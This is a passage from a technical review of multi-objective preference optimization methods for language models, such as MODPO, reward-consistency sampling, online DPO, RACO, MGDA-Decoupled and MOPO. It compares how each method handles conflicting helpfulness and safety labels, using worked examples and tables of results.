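| 0.1 | 41 | 0.282 | 0.573 |
| 0.2 | 46 | 0.289 | 0.582 |
| 0.4 | 84 | 0.343 | 0.628 |
| 0.6 | 125 | 0.428 | 0.684 |
| 0.8 | 217 | 0.520 | 0.696 |
| 0.9 | 275 | 0.547 | 0.690 |

With a weight of 0.1 on helpfulness, answers shrank by four fifths from the reference model's 202 words, although most of the labels favoured longer answers. A model whose training had stalled would have stayed near 202 words, and one that could only follow the majority of labels would have written more. Answer length rose steadily with the weight on helpfulness, so the weight also worked as a control. At 0.4, answers were less than half as long as the reference model's and scored about the same for helpfulness.

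The expected-loss calculation accounts for this result. As a simplification, suppose that length is the only difference between answers and that the network learns one gap $h$, longer over shorter, for all prompts. A majority of 77.4% corresponds to a helpfulness gap of 1.23. If $g$ is the reward gap in favour of the shorter answer, the optimum is

$$h^* = 1.23\,w_k - (1-w_k)\,g.$$

At $w_k = 0.1$, the labels contribute only 0.12, so any $g$ above 0.14 makes the optimum negative. At $w_k = 0.9$, $g$ would have to exceed 11 to do so.

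This happens because of how the gradient weights the labels. With $g = 1$ and $w_k = 0.1$, a label for the longer answer starts with a weight of about 0.0001, and a label for the shorter one starts at 0.9999. Most of the labels therefore contribute almost nothing, as Badrinath and colleagues say. The remaining 22.6%, which are for shorter answers, contribute nearly all of the gradient.

This is a favourable case for MODPO because contrary labels were plentiful, whereas the A/B example breaks even at one in 400. Every answer also has a length, so what the network learns about length on one prompt applies to all the others. An answer's safety depends much more on the particular request.

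Part of the 80% reduction arises because the reference model tends to repeat itself. Tsoi and Dönmez generated the answers again with a repetition penalty and a block on repeated four-token sequences. The reference model's average fell to 88 words and the 0.1 model's to 33, so the 0.1 model's answers were still more than 60% shorter. Helpfulness fell from 0.600 to 0.537, a slightly larger drop than in the original test.

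The result also held when training pairs were limited to 512 tokens instead of 2,048. The lower limit kept about a third of the data and raised the conflict rate to 84.1%. Answers at a weight of 0.1 then averaged 82 words, compared with 174 for the reference model. The effect was smaller, but this can't be attributed to the higher conflict rate because the data also changed.

### Repetition that looked like conflict

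The UltraFeedback models did degenerate in a different sense, by giving long, repetitive answers. With ordinary decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, some averaged over 900 words per answer, compared with 234 for the reference model. More than 95% of the answers from the worst models repeated a four-token sequence.

Helpfulness often fell along with the second objective. When the second objective was honesty and helpfulness had a weight of 0.1, for example, helpfulness fell from 0.430 to 0.391 and honesty from 0.532 to 0.394. If the two objectives had simply been in conflict, one score should have risen as the other fell.

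On average, blocking repetition raised the UltraFeedback models' helpfulness scores by 0.137 and their scores on the second objective by 0.125, but it barely changed the HelpSteer scores. The second objective matters most here, so the next table compares the models' scores on it with the reference model's score under the same decoding.

| Second objective | Reference model | Range across MODPO models |
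|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.535 | 0.548–0.553 |
| Instruction-following | 0.504 | 0.536–0.549 |
| Truthfulness | 0.595 | 0.543–0.574 |

All these MODPO models were also about 0.1 more helpful than the reference model. Honesty and instruction-following therefore improved along with helpfulness at every weight, as expected from their high correlations. Truthfulness remained below the reference model's and was lowest where helpfulness had the most weight, which looks like a real but modest trade-off.

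Tsoi and Dönmez do not treat this as proof that the objectives are compatible. The new decoding changed the content of the answers as well as their length, and the evaluator may penalise repetition more than a person would. ArmoRM was also trained on both datasets. Tsoi and Dönmez suggest that GPT-4's scores in UltraFeedback favour length more than the human scores in HelpSteer do, which could have trained the models to ramble. Anyone comparing multi-objective methods should therefore check length and repetition before attributing a poor score to conflict. Badrinath and colleagues found similar rambling in DPO, and if their MODPO models inherited it, it may have affected their safety and reading-level scores too.

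### Training the margin on conflicting pairs

Tsoi and Dönmez also tried to isolate the effect of conflict. They trained the auxiliary reward model either only on pairs where the objectives disagreed or only on pairs where they agreed, and left the helpfulness pairs in the MODPO loss unchanged.

The training pairs for instruction-following were up to 512 tokens long. At a helpfulness weight of 0.2, the reward model trained on conflicting pairs led to an instruction-following score of 0.522, above the reference model's 0.509, while helpfulness stayed level. With a reward model trained on both kinds of pair, instruction-following fell to 0.463. But answers averaged 270 words with the first reward model and 738 with the second, so length could again explain the difference.

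The results for shorter answers were unstable. One reward model learned only from pairs in which the shorter answer was also the more helpful. With a 2,048-token limit and a helpfulness weight of 0.1, training with this reward model produced 109-word answers that scored higher for helpfulness than the reference model's. With a 512-token limit, the same procedure produced 756-word answers that scored lower. The subsets also differed in size and content, so Tsoi and Dönmez describe the results as suggestive rather than causal.

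This experiment changes what the auxiliary reward model learns, but the gradient argument is about the pairs in the MODPO loss. A more direct test would keep the reward model fixed, remove the pairs where the auxiliary objective agrees with the helpfulness label, and check whether training can still move the model towards the auxiliary objective.

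## Methods that let another objective overturn the label

MODPO reaches the correct gap of −2 on the A/B pair only if some helpfulness labels favour B, on that pair or on similar ones. Other methods also train on paired responses but shift the model towards B by other means. Some change the pairs or their labels before computing the loss. Others regress on reward scores, give each objective its own DPO loss, or treat safety as a constraint. Each has a drawback, such as discarded data, extra reward models, more sampling, or a final model that doesn't match the weights a user asked for.

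### Keeping only the pairs that agree

The simplest way to handle a conflicting pair is to delete it. *Reward Consistency* (Xu, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a pair as reward-consistent if the preferred response has the higher reward on every objective. In HelpSteer2, a popular helpfulness dataset, 40% of pairs fail this test when the other objective is harmlessness.

They justify the rule with a lemma about the gradient. Let $G_1$ be the gradient for the label objective alone and $G_{1+2}$ the gradient once MODPO or SPO has added the margin. According to the lemma, the change $G_{1+2} - G_1$ never opposes $G_1$ on a consistent pair and always opposes it on any other pair. This restates part of the gradient argument against MODPO. The rule isn't exact for MODPO, though, because dividing by $w_k$ can make MODPO's gradient larger than DPO's even on a mildly conflicting pair.

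To test the rule, Xu and colleagues trained a Llama 3 model with DPO on safety labels, then on helpfulness labels from UltraFeedback. They measured how often the model responded harmlessly to AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and how often GPT-4o preferred its answers to ordinary instructions over those of the supervised model.

| Helpfulness pairs used | Harmless responses | Helpfulness win rate |
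|---|---|---|
| None (safety training only) | 90.4% | 35.9% |
| All | 56.5% | 72.3% |
| Only inconsistent pairs | 43.1% | 74.1% |
| Only consistent pairs | 91.0% | 43.4% |

Filtering preserved safety but delivered only about a fifth of the gain in helpfulness. The smaller dataset can't fully explain this, because the inconsistent pairs were also a subset and gave the largest gain. The pairs that the filter removed apparently contained much of what the model could learn about helpfulness.

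### Sampling responses that are better on both

Reward Consistency Sampling (RCS) creates new pairs to try to recover this loss. For each prompt, Xu and colleagues sample eight more responses and add them to the original two. They score all ten on every objective, usually with the implicit rewards of models trained by DPO. They then keep the pair with the largest gap on the objective they are currently training, choosing only from pairs in which one response scores higher on every objective. With 10,000 prompts, this means generating 80,000 responses and scoring 100,000 on each objective.

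Eight samples were enough to find a consistent pair for every prompt when there were two objectives, and for all but 30 prompts when there were three. The new pairs work with any loss that takes preference pairs. The next table gives the harmless rate, then the helpfulness win rate. The helpfulness prompts come from UltraFeedback. "Merged" means the safety and helpfulness pairs were simply combined into one dataset.

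| Loss | Original pairs | Merged pairs | RCS pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 56.5% / 72.3% | 76.5% / 63.7% | 84.4% / 71.1% |
| MODPO | 42.5% / 79.0% | 69.4% / 75.0% | 65.0% / 81.4% |
| SPO | 62.7% / 66.1% | 80.4% / 51.1% | 88.1% / 69.2% |

The abstract reports an average improvement of 13.37% in both scores. That figure is the rise in the mean of the two scores for DPO in this table, although helpfulness fell by 1.2 points. With HelpSteer2 as the source, RCS raised both scores for all three losses.

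MODPO's low harmless rate on the original pairs is weak evidence of how it behaves under conflict. Xu and colleagues gave helpfulness a weight of 0.9 and safety only 0.1, and the result is close to the 38.5% for DPO trained only on helpfulness labels. If the rewards that select the RCS pairs also supply the margin, every margin is positive, so no label starts with a vanishing weight.

An ablation with DPO on HelpSteer2 tested the two selection rules separately. Choosing the pair with the largest helpfulness gap, without requiring consistency, gave a harmless rate of 70.0% and a win rate of 69.6%. Choosing a consistent pair at random gave 86.7% and 55.0%. RCS, which uses both rules, fell between them on both measures, at 84.2% and 62.9%. The consistency rule therefore improves safety, as intended, but reduces helpfulness somewhat.

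Neither rule settles the choice between A and B. If those are the only two responses, the prompt has no consistent pair and is dropped. If sampling finds C, the safe explanation, there are two consistent pairs. C leads B by 3 on helpfulness and A by only 1, so RCS keeps C over B when it is training helpfulness. It discards C over A, the pair that would teach the model not to answer the dangerous request. Safety training in an earlier round may already have taught the model this, but the selection rule does not. The rule also does not depend on the user's weights, because a pair that is consistent at one weighting is consistent at all of them.

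Li and colleagues' SIPO framework aims for responses like C. The language model generates candidates, and those that beat both original responses on the objectives become the new winners. For the example prompt, this adds preferences for C over both A and B, so training shifts probability from the bare refusal and the dangerous answer to C. The conflict remains if the model cannot write a response like C or if the reward scores are not accurate enough to identify it.

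### Changing the labels

*Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO* (Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) introduced multi-objective online DPO (MO-ODPO). Each training step draws a set of weights, adds them to the prompt, and samples responses from the current model. Reward models score the responses, and the response with the higher weighted sum becomes the preferred one. At equal weights, B beats A by 3 to 1, but at a helpfulness weight of 0.8, A wins by 1.6 to 1.2. The model learns to respond to the weights in its prompt, so one model can cover the whole range of weights.

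CPO labels pairs in a similar way, but from stored responses. If responses are instead sampled from the current model, C can enter the data as soon as the model produces it. However, this requires generating responses throughout training and a reward model for every objective, which brings back much of the overhead that DPO was meant to avoid.

A combined label gets the direction right but discards the size of the difference. If the higher weighted sum always wins, B wins every A/B comparison at equal weights, and DPO has no finite optimum on the pair. The model's margin passes −2 and keeps falling, although more slowly as the model stops producing A and the pair turns up less often. Sampling the label so that B wins with probability $\sigma(2)$, or 88%, would restore the correct target.

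Labels can also come from people. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* proposes choosing both which pair to label next and which objective to ask about. For A and B, a developer could pay for a safety judgement to get the label for B that MODPO's data may lack. This approach spends a limited labelling budget on the most informative labels and doesn't discard conflicting pairs. However, an extra label records only which response won, and how much that should count depends on the loss.

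### Regressing on the reward gap

If reward scores exist for every objective, a developer can do without winners and losers. Let $\Delta R$ be the weighted sum of rewards for the first response in a pair minus that for the second, and let $h$ be the implicit reward gap in the same order. The regression loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{reg}} = \mathbb{E}\big[(h - \Delta R)^2\big].$$

For A and B at equal weights, $\Delta R = 1 - 3 = -2$. The loss is zero at $h = -2$, which is the gap in the ideal model, and positive otherwise. The formula doesn't use the label, so if the scores are right, it makes no difference whether 88% or all of the labellers prefer A.

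The gradient shows why this loss can do what MODPO's can't on a single pair:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{reg}} = 2\beta\,(h - \Delta R)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(A \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(B \mid x)\big].$$

The factor $h - \Delta R$ is $+2$ at the start of training, so gradient descent lowers A relative to B. The factor is zero when $h = -2$ and $-1$ when $h = -3$, where gradient descent raises A relative to B. Listing B first flips the signs of $h$, $\Delta R$ and their difference, but does not change the update. The corresponding factor in MODPO is between 0 and 1, so it can shrink but never change sign.

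Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues (2024) use this form of loss in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* to address a problem with plain DPO, whose implicit rewards can grow without limit when each pair has one label. They first train a reward model on the preferences, then fit the language model's reward gaps to the reward model's scores. They also propose training against a family of reward models to guard against errors in any one of them.

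*REBEL* (Gao, Chang and colleagues, 2024) applies the regression repeatedly. Each round samples pairs from the current model and fits the change in log-odds since the last round to the reward gap. With the step size set to $1/\beta$, one round takes the A/B pair to −2. A second round would take it to −4, because it starts from the previous round's model. The pair stays at −2 only if the reward includes the KL penalty relative to the original reference model, which leaves nothing for the second round to correct.

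Both methods were designed for a single reward, but a weighted sum can take its place. MODPO with random labels in both orders has the same minimum as these methods on every pair, as the section on its guarantee explained, but it weights errors differently. Its logistic loss gives no label a weight above 1 in the gradient, whereas a squared error weights each pair in proportion to its error. A pair that is 10 away from its target therefore gets five times the weight of one that is 2 away. This matters for rewards with very large gaps, such as the relevance score.

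MODPO learns helpfulness directly from the labels, so it needs reward functions only for the auxiliary objectives. Regression also needs one for helpfulness, on a comparable scale. Contrary labels therefore still affect regression, but through the training of that reward model. If the reward model were fitted to unanimous labels, as in the earlier example, the target would be −1, and the policy would move only half as far towards refusing as it should.

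### One DPO loss per objective

A developer who has labels for every objective but no trustworthy scores can give each objective its own DPO loss and minimise the weighted sum $\sum_i w_i \mathcal{L}_i$. This is the loss-weighting baseline from the MODPO preprint, called DPO LW in later papers. The A/B pair now has a separate safety label, so the safety loss can push the model towards B directly.

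However, the push does not depend on the sizes of the two reward gaps. As the opening section showed, one-sided labels put the minimum where $\sigma(h)$ equals the helpfulness weight. At equal weights this gives $h = 0$, which is not the ideal gap, and other weights miss it too.

| Helpfulness weight | Ideal $h$ for A over B | $h$ from weighted DPO losses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −4.4 | −1.39 |
| 0.5 | −2 | 0 |
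| 0.75 | 0 | 1.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.39 |

A developer could still get a gap of −2 by lowering the helpfulness weight to 0.12, but this would set the gap to −2 on every conflicting pair with one-sided labels. That includes the mild pair where A led by 0.5 on helpfulness and trailed by 0.8 on safety, for which the ideal gap at equal weights is −0.15. No single weight can be right for both pairs, because their labels are the same.

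Methods from multi-task learning keep these separate losses but combine the gradients based on their directions at each step, instead of taking a fixed weighted sum.

### RACO: correcting the weighted gradient

Chen and colleagues call their method RACO, for reward-free alignment for conflicting objectives. It builds on conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad), an algorithm from 2021, and adds a clipping step. Each update works as follows:

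1. Compute the DPO gradient $g_i$ for each objective and the weighted gradient $g_0 = \sum_i w_i g_i$.
2. Look for a better direction within a distance of $c\,\|g_0\|$ from $g_0$, where $c$ is between 0 and 1. The best direction is the one that most helps whichever objective would improve least. Solving this gives mixing coefficients $p_i$ that sum to 1.
3. Reduce any $p_i$ that exceeds the user's weight, so that $\tilde p_i = \min(p_i, w_i)$.
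4. Form the mixture $\tilde G = \sum_i \tilde p_i g_i$, rescale it to length $c\,\|g_0\|$, add it to $g_0$ and take a step against the result.

The third step, clipping, is new. Chen and colleagues found that CAGrad often over-corrects towards an objective that the user cares little about. In their example, two objectives with weights of 0.05 and 0.95 always disagree on two prompts. At the first step, CAGrad gives the objective weighted 0.05 a coefficient of 0.69, and the correction points partly against the weighted gradient (cosine −0.46). Clipping reduces the coefficient to 0.05, which raises the cosine to 0.98.

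| Method | Weighted loss after 1 step | Weighted loss after 100 steps | Loss on the 5% objective after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain weighted gradient | 0.42 | 0.20 | 2.87 |
| CAGrad | 0.44 | 0.27 | 1.77 |
| CAGrad with clipping | 0.39 | 0.22 | 2.19 |

All three methods start from a weighted loss of 0.46. After one step, the clipped method has the lowest loss, mostly because its step is longer. A correction nearly parallel to $g_0$ multiplies the step length by almost $1 + c$. After 100 steps, the plain weighted gradient has the lowest loss and has practically reached the minimum of 0.199, which can be calculated exactly because the labels always conflict.

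### What RACO converges to

Chen and colleagues prove that with a small enough fixed step size, any point at which RACO's parameters settle is a critical point of the weighted loss $\mathcal{L}_w = \sum_i w_i \mathcal{L}_i$, and therefore Pareto critical for the separate losses. The idea of the proof is short. The correction is shorter than $g_0$ because $c$ is below 1, so it can slow progress on the weighted loss but never reverse it. After $T$ steps, the smallest squared gradient of the weighted loss so far is at most

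$$\frac{2\,\mathcal{L}_w(\theta_0)}{\eta\,(1-c^2)\,T},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\theta_0$ the starting parameters. With $c = 0.8$, this bound is 2.8 times as large as for the plain weighted gradient, which is the case $c = 0$.

A second theorem shows that, for two objectives, CAGrad with clipping guarantees at least as large a fall in the weighted loss at each step as CAGrad without it. The theorem doesn't compare RACO with the plain weighted gradient.

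The convergence result ties RACO to the user's weights, which many gradient-combining methods ignore. It also means that RACO converges to critical points of the same weighted loss that DPO LW minimises, so it inherits that loss's compromise. In the A/B pair, for example, the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, so every mixture of them lies on the same line, and a correction shorter than $g_0$ can't reverse the update. At equal weights RACO converges to $h = 0$, just as DPO LW does. Any advantage over DPO LW has to come from the path RACO takes when training a complicated network, from which of several critical points it reaches, or from stopping before it converges.

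The theorem also doesn't guarantee Pareto optimality, and it assumes exact gradients rather than the estimates from random batches used in practice. It doesn't cover how many labelled pairs are needed or how the result generalises to new prompts. Chen and colleagues state most of these limits.

### How RACO performed

The experiments used models with 4 to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. One task was summarising Reddit posts. People labelled the summaries for quality, and an automatic rule marked the shorter one in each pair as more concise. The two labels disagreed on 60% of the 92,858 pairs. At quality weights of 0.2 and 0.8, DPO LW generally improved the objective with more weight but worsened the other, as did AMoPO, a related method that needs neither reward models nor a reference model. RACO improved both objectives.

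This is less direct evidence about conflict than it seems. Chen and colleagues score each objective by the average of $\sigma(\log \pi(y^+) - \log \pi(y^-))$ over held-out pairs, where $y^+$ is that objective's winner. When the objectives disagree on a pair, the winner and loser swap, so the two scores for that pair always add up to 1. Any rise in the combined score must therefore come from pairs on which quality and conciseness agree. RACO may well learn those pairs better, which is useful, but this measurement can't show that it resolves the disagreements better.

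Tests on generated text avoid this problem. RACO also had the better Pareto front when judge models scored summaries for quality and faithfulness to the original post, and its lead was clearest when the weights were unequal. On BeaverTails, GPT-5.1 was instructed to put harmlessness first and compared RACO's answers with those of the two baselines. RACO won most of these comparisons, with win rates as high as 79%, but in one case its win rate was 43%. At high harmlessness weights, its answers were often slightly less harmless than the baselines' but much more helpful.

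One of the published examples resembles the choice between B and C. When asked for an explicit sex scene, the Qwen model trained with a harmlessness weight of 0.8 refused in one sentence. When trained with equal weights, it also refused but offered to write a romantic scene instead. One example can't show how often this happens or whether the other methods would do the same.

RACO needs labels for every objective and a separate gradient for each, but no reward model. The constant $c$ also needs tuning. Chen and colleagues used 0.4 for the instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models, 0.7 for the instruction-tuned Gemma ones and 0.8 for the base models. They didn't run MODPO itself, so the results don't show whether separate labels work better than a margin.

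### MGDA-Decoupled: balancing without weights

The multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) takes no weights from the user. It looks for the mixture of gradients with the smallest length, because a step against that mixture improves every objective whenever any step can. A known weakness is that objectives with small gradients get most of the influence, even when they are already nearly solved.

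Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska (2026), in *MGDA-DECOUPLED*, address this by dividing each gradient by its loss before choosing the mixture:

$$\min_{c_1,\dots,c_k \ge 0} \Big\| \sum_i c_i \frac{\nabla \mathcal{L}_i}{\mathcal{L}_i} \Big\| \quad \text{with } \sum_i c_i = 1.$$

The algorithm then applies the coefficients $c_i$ to the original gradients. A large loss with a small gradient suggests that an objective is still far from its optimum, so the algorithm gives that objective a larger coefficient.

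The A/B pair shows what this does to an outright conflict. Suppose again that the labels are one-sided. The original MGDA would never move, because some mixture of two opposed gradients always has length zero. MGDA-Decoupled does move, and working through its formula for two objectives gives a change in $h$ proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{safe}}} - \frac{1}{\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{help}}}.$$

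This is zero when the two losses are equal, which happens at $h = 0$. If the model favours A, the helpfulness loss is smaller and the update lowers $h$. If it favours B, the update raises $h$. The method therefore ends at the same point as equally weighted DPO losses, and the user has no weight to adjust that point.

The example also shows that an update may not improve every objective, since on this pair one loss rises whenever the other falls. An update can also fail to improve every objective when a joint improvement exists. The coefficients are chosen for the scaled gradients but applied to the original gradients, so an objective with a much larger loss can dominate the update.

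Vári-Kakas and colleagues first tried MGDA-Decoupled on a two-dimensional problem whose two losses share a minimum but differ greatly in steepness. It reached the minimum in 265 steps, compared with 1,201 for equal weights, while the original MGDA stalled. This shows faster optimisation when the objectives are compatible, but it doesn't test conflicting objectives.

The language-model experiments used 49,000 UltraFeedback prompts for training, with four responses to each. Helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following each had a separate set of preference pairs, which excluded pairs with tied scores on that objective. GPT-4o compared the trained models' answers with the highest-scoring response in the dataset. For Gemma 2 with 2.6 billion parameters, MGDA-Decoupled raised the net win rate (wins minus losses) by 2.3 points over the starting model, and no other method's gain was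 statistically significant. For Qwen 2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, MGDA-Decoupled raised it by 4.7 points.

Much of this gain doesn't depend on the geometry of the gradients. MGDA-Decoupled beat equal weighting on all four objectives for both models, which Vári-Kakas and colleagues take as a sign that it came closer to the Pareto front. But it led by only 0.3 to 1.4 points on each objective, and they tested each method for significance against the starting model rather than against equal weighting. They also note that the four objectives overlap, so the data contain relatively little conflict.

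On Qwen 2.5, a variant that scales every gradient to the same length did better on three of the four objectives and worse on the other. The two algorithms evidently reach different compromises, and the main drawback of leaving out the weights is that nobody chose either compromise. The extra computation grows with the square of the number of objectives, but with four it was negligible compared with computing the gradients themselves.

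This method also loses the size of score differences. UltraFeedback rates responses from 1 to 5, and converting the ratings to pairs removes the distinction between a 1-point lead and a 4-point lead. Vári-Kakas and colleagues suggest using the original scores directly in future work, which would bring the method closer to the regression losses above.

### Floors instead of weights

Weights are hard to choose because they have no plain meaning. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, ask what "0.6 helpful, 0.4 safe" would imply. Their method, MOPO, maximises one primary objective and sets a minimum level for each of the others:

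$$\max_\pi\ p(\pi \succ \mu) - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to}\quad q_i(\pi \succ \mu) \ge b_i.$$

Here $\mu$ is the model that produced the responses in the dataset. The term $p(\pi \succ \mu)$ is the probability that a response from the trained model beats one from $\mu$ on the primary objective, and $q_i$ is the same probability for secondary objective $i$. The floor is $b_i$, and $\tau$ sets the strength of the KL penalty.

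Suppose $\mu$ produces A and B equally often, and helpfulness is the primary objective. Against a random response from $\mu$, A wins on safety about 25% of the time and B about 75%, since half of each response's comparisons are with itself and count as ties. A safety floor of 0.7 therefore limits A to at most 10% of the model's responses, and a floor of 0.6 limits it to 30%. These limits are nearly the same whether the labels are unanimous or follow Bradley-Terry. The safety floor can therefore override the helpfulness label even when no helpfulness label favours B, and a developer can read the floor as a win rate.

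The constraint doesn't reflect how dangerous A is, because a safety gap of 60 would give almost the same probabilities as a gap of 6. It also applies to the average over prompts, so a model could meet its safety floor by being extra cautious on most requests and still answer some dangerous ones.

### Running MOPO on stored data

To enforce the floors, MOPO gives each secondary objective a multiplier $\lambda_i$, which rises when the objective is below its floor and falls when there is room to spare. For given multipliers, the solution weights each response by

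$$\rho(y) = \exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\tau}\big[p(y \succ \mu) + \textstyle\sum_i \lambda_i\, q_i(y \succ \mu)\big] - 1\Big).$$

In the example, a multiplier above about 0.77 on safety gives B more weight than A. MOPO still adds up the objectives, but its algorithm finds the weights on them needed to meet the floors. The model then learns by imitation, with each stored response weighted by $\rho(y)$. As in UPO's extra term, the response weights are always positive, so a bad response loses probability only because better ones gain it.

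A win rate estimated from limited data may be too high, so the true win rate could fall below the floor. Agnihotri and colleagues therefore apply the floor to a pessimistic estimate. To compute it, the algorithm reweights the responses to make each secondary objective look as bad as possible within a set KL distance of the reference model.

In practice, nobody knows which floors are attainable. The algorithm therefore periodically resets each floor to a fraction of the level that an earlier version of the model achieved, and makes that version the new reference model. This avoids a search over floors, but the floors can fall over time. If the fraction is 0.9 and the model is at its floor at every reset, a floor of 0.7 falls to 0.41 after five resets. The KL penalty also no longer ties the model to its starting point. A developer who needs a guaranteed level of safety would have to keep the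 floor fixed and accept that it may be unattainable.

After checking the algorithm on small problems with known answers, Agnihotri and colleagues trained language models, mostly with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on human preference data. Their three-objective test used Zephyr 7B and 2,000 prompts, and a separate reward model scored each objective. PARM, one of the baselines, takes the user's weights when it generates an answer.

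| Method | Helpful | Humorous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| MODPO | 0.04 | −0.09 | 0.08 |
| DPO on agreeing pairs only | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| PARM | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| MOPO | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

MOPO beat MODPO on every objective, and PARM was better than MOPO only on harmlessness. In the two-objective test of helpfulness and harmlessness with the OpenChat model, MOPO scored 0.43 and 0.41, while MODPO scored 0.35 and 0.33. The standard deviations over five runs were 0.04 to 0.05, so MOPO led by about two standard deviations on each score.

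The baseline that trains only on pairs where the objectives agree did better than MODPO with Zephyr, but with OpenChat it scored 0.28 and 0.26, the lowest of all the methods on both objectives. Whether discarding the conflicting pairs hurts performance more than mishandling them seems to depend on the model and the data.
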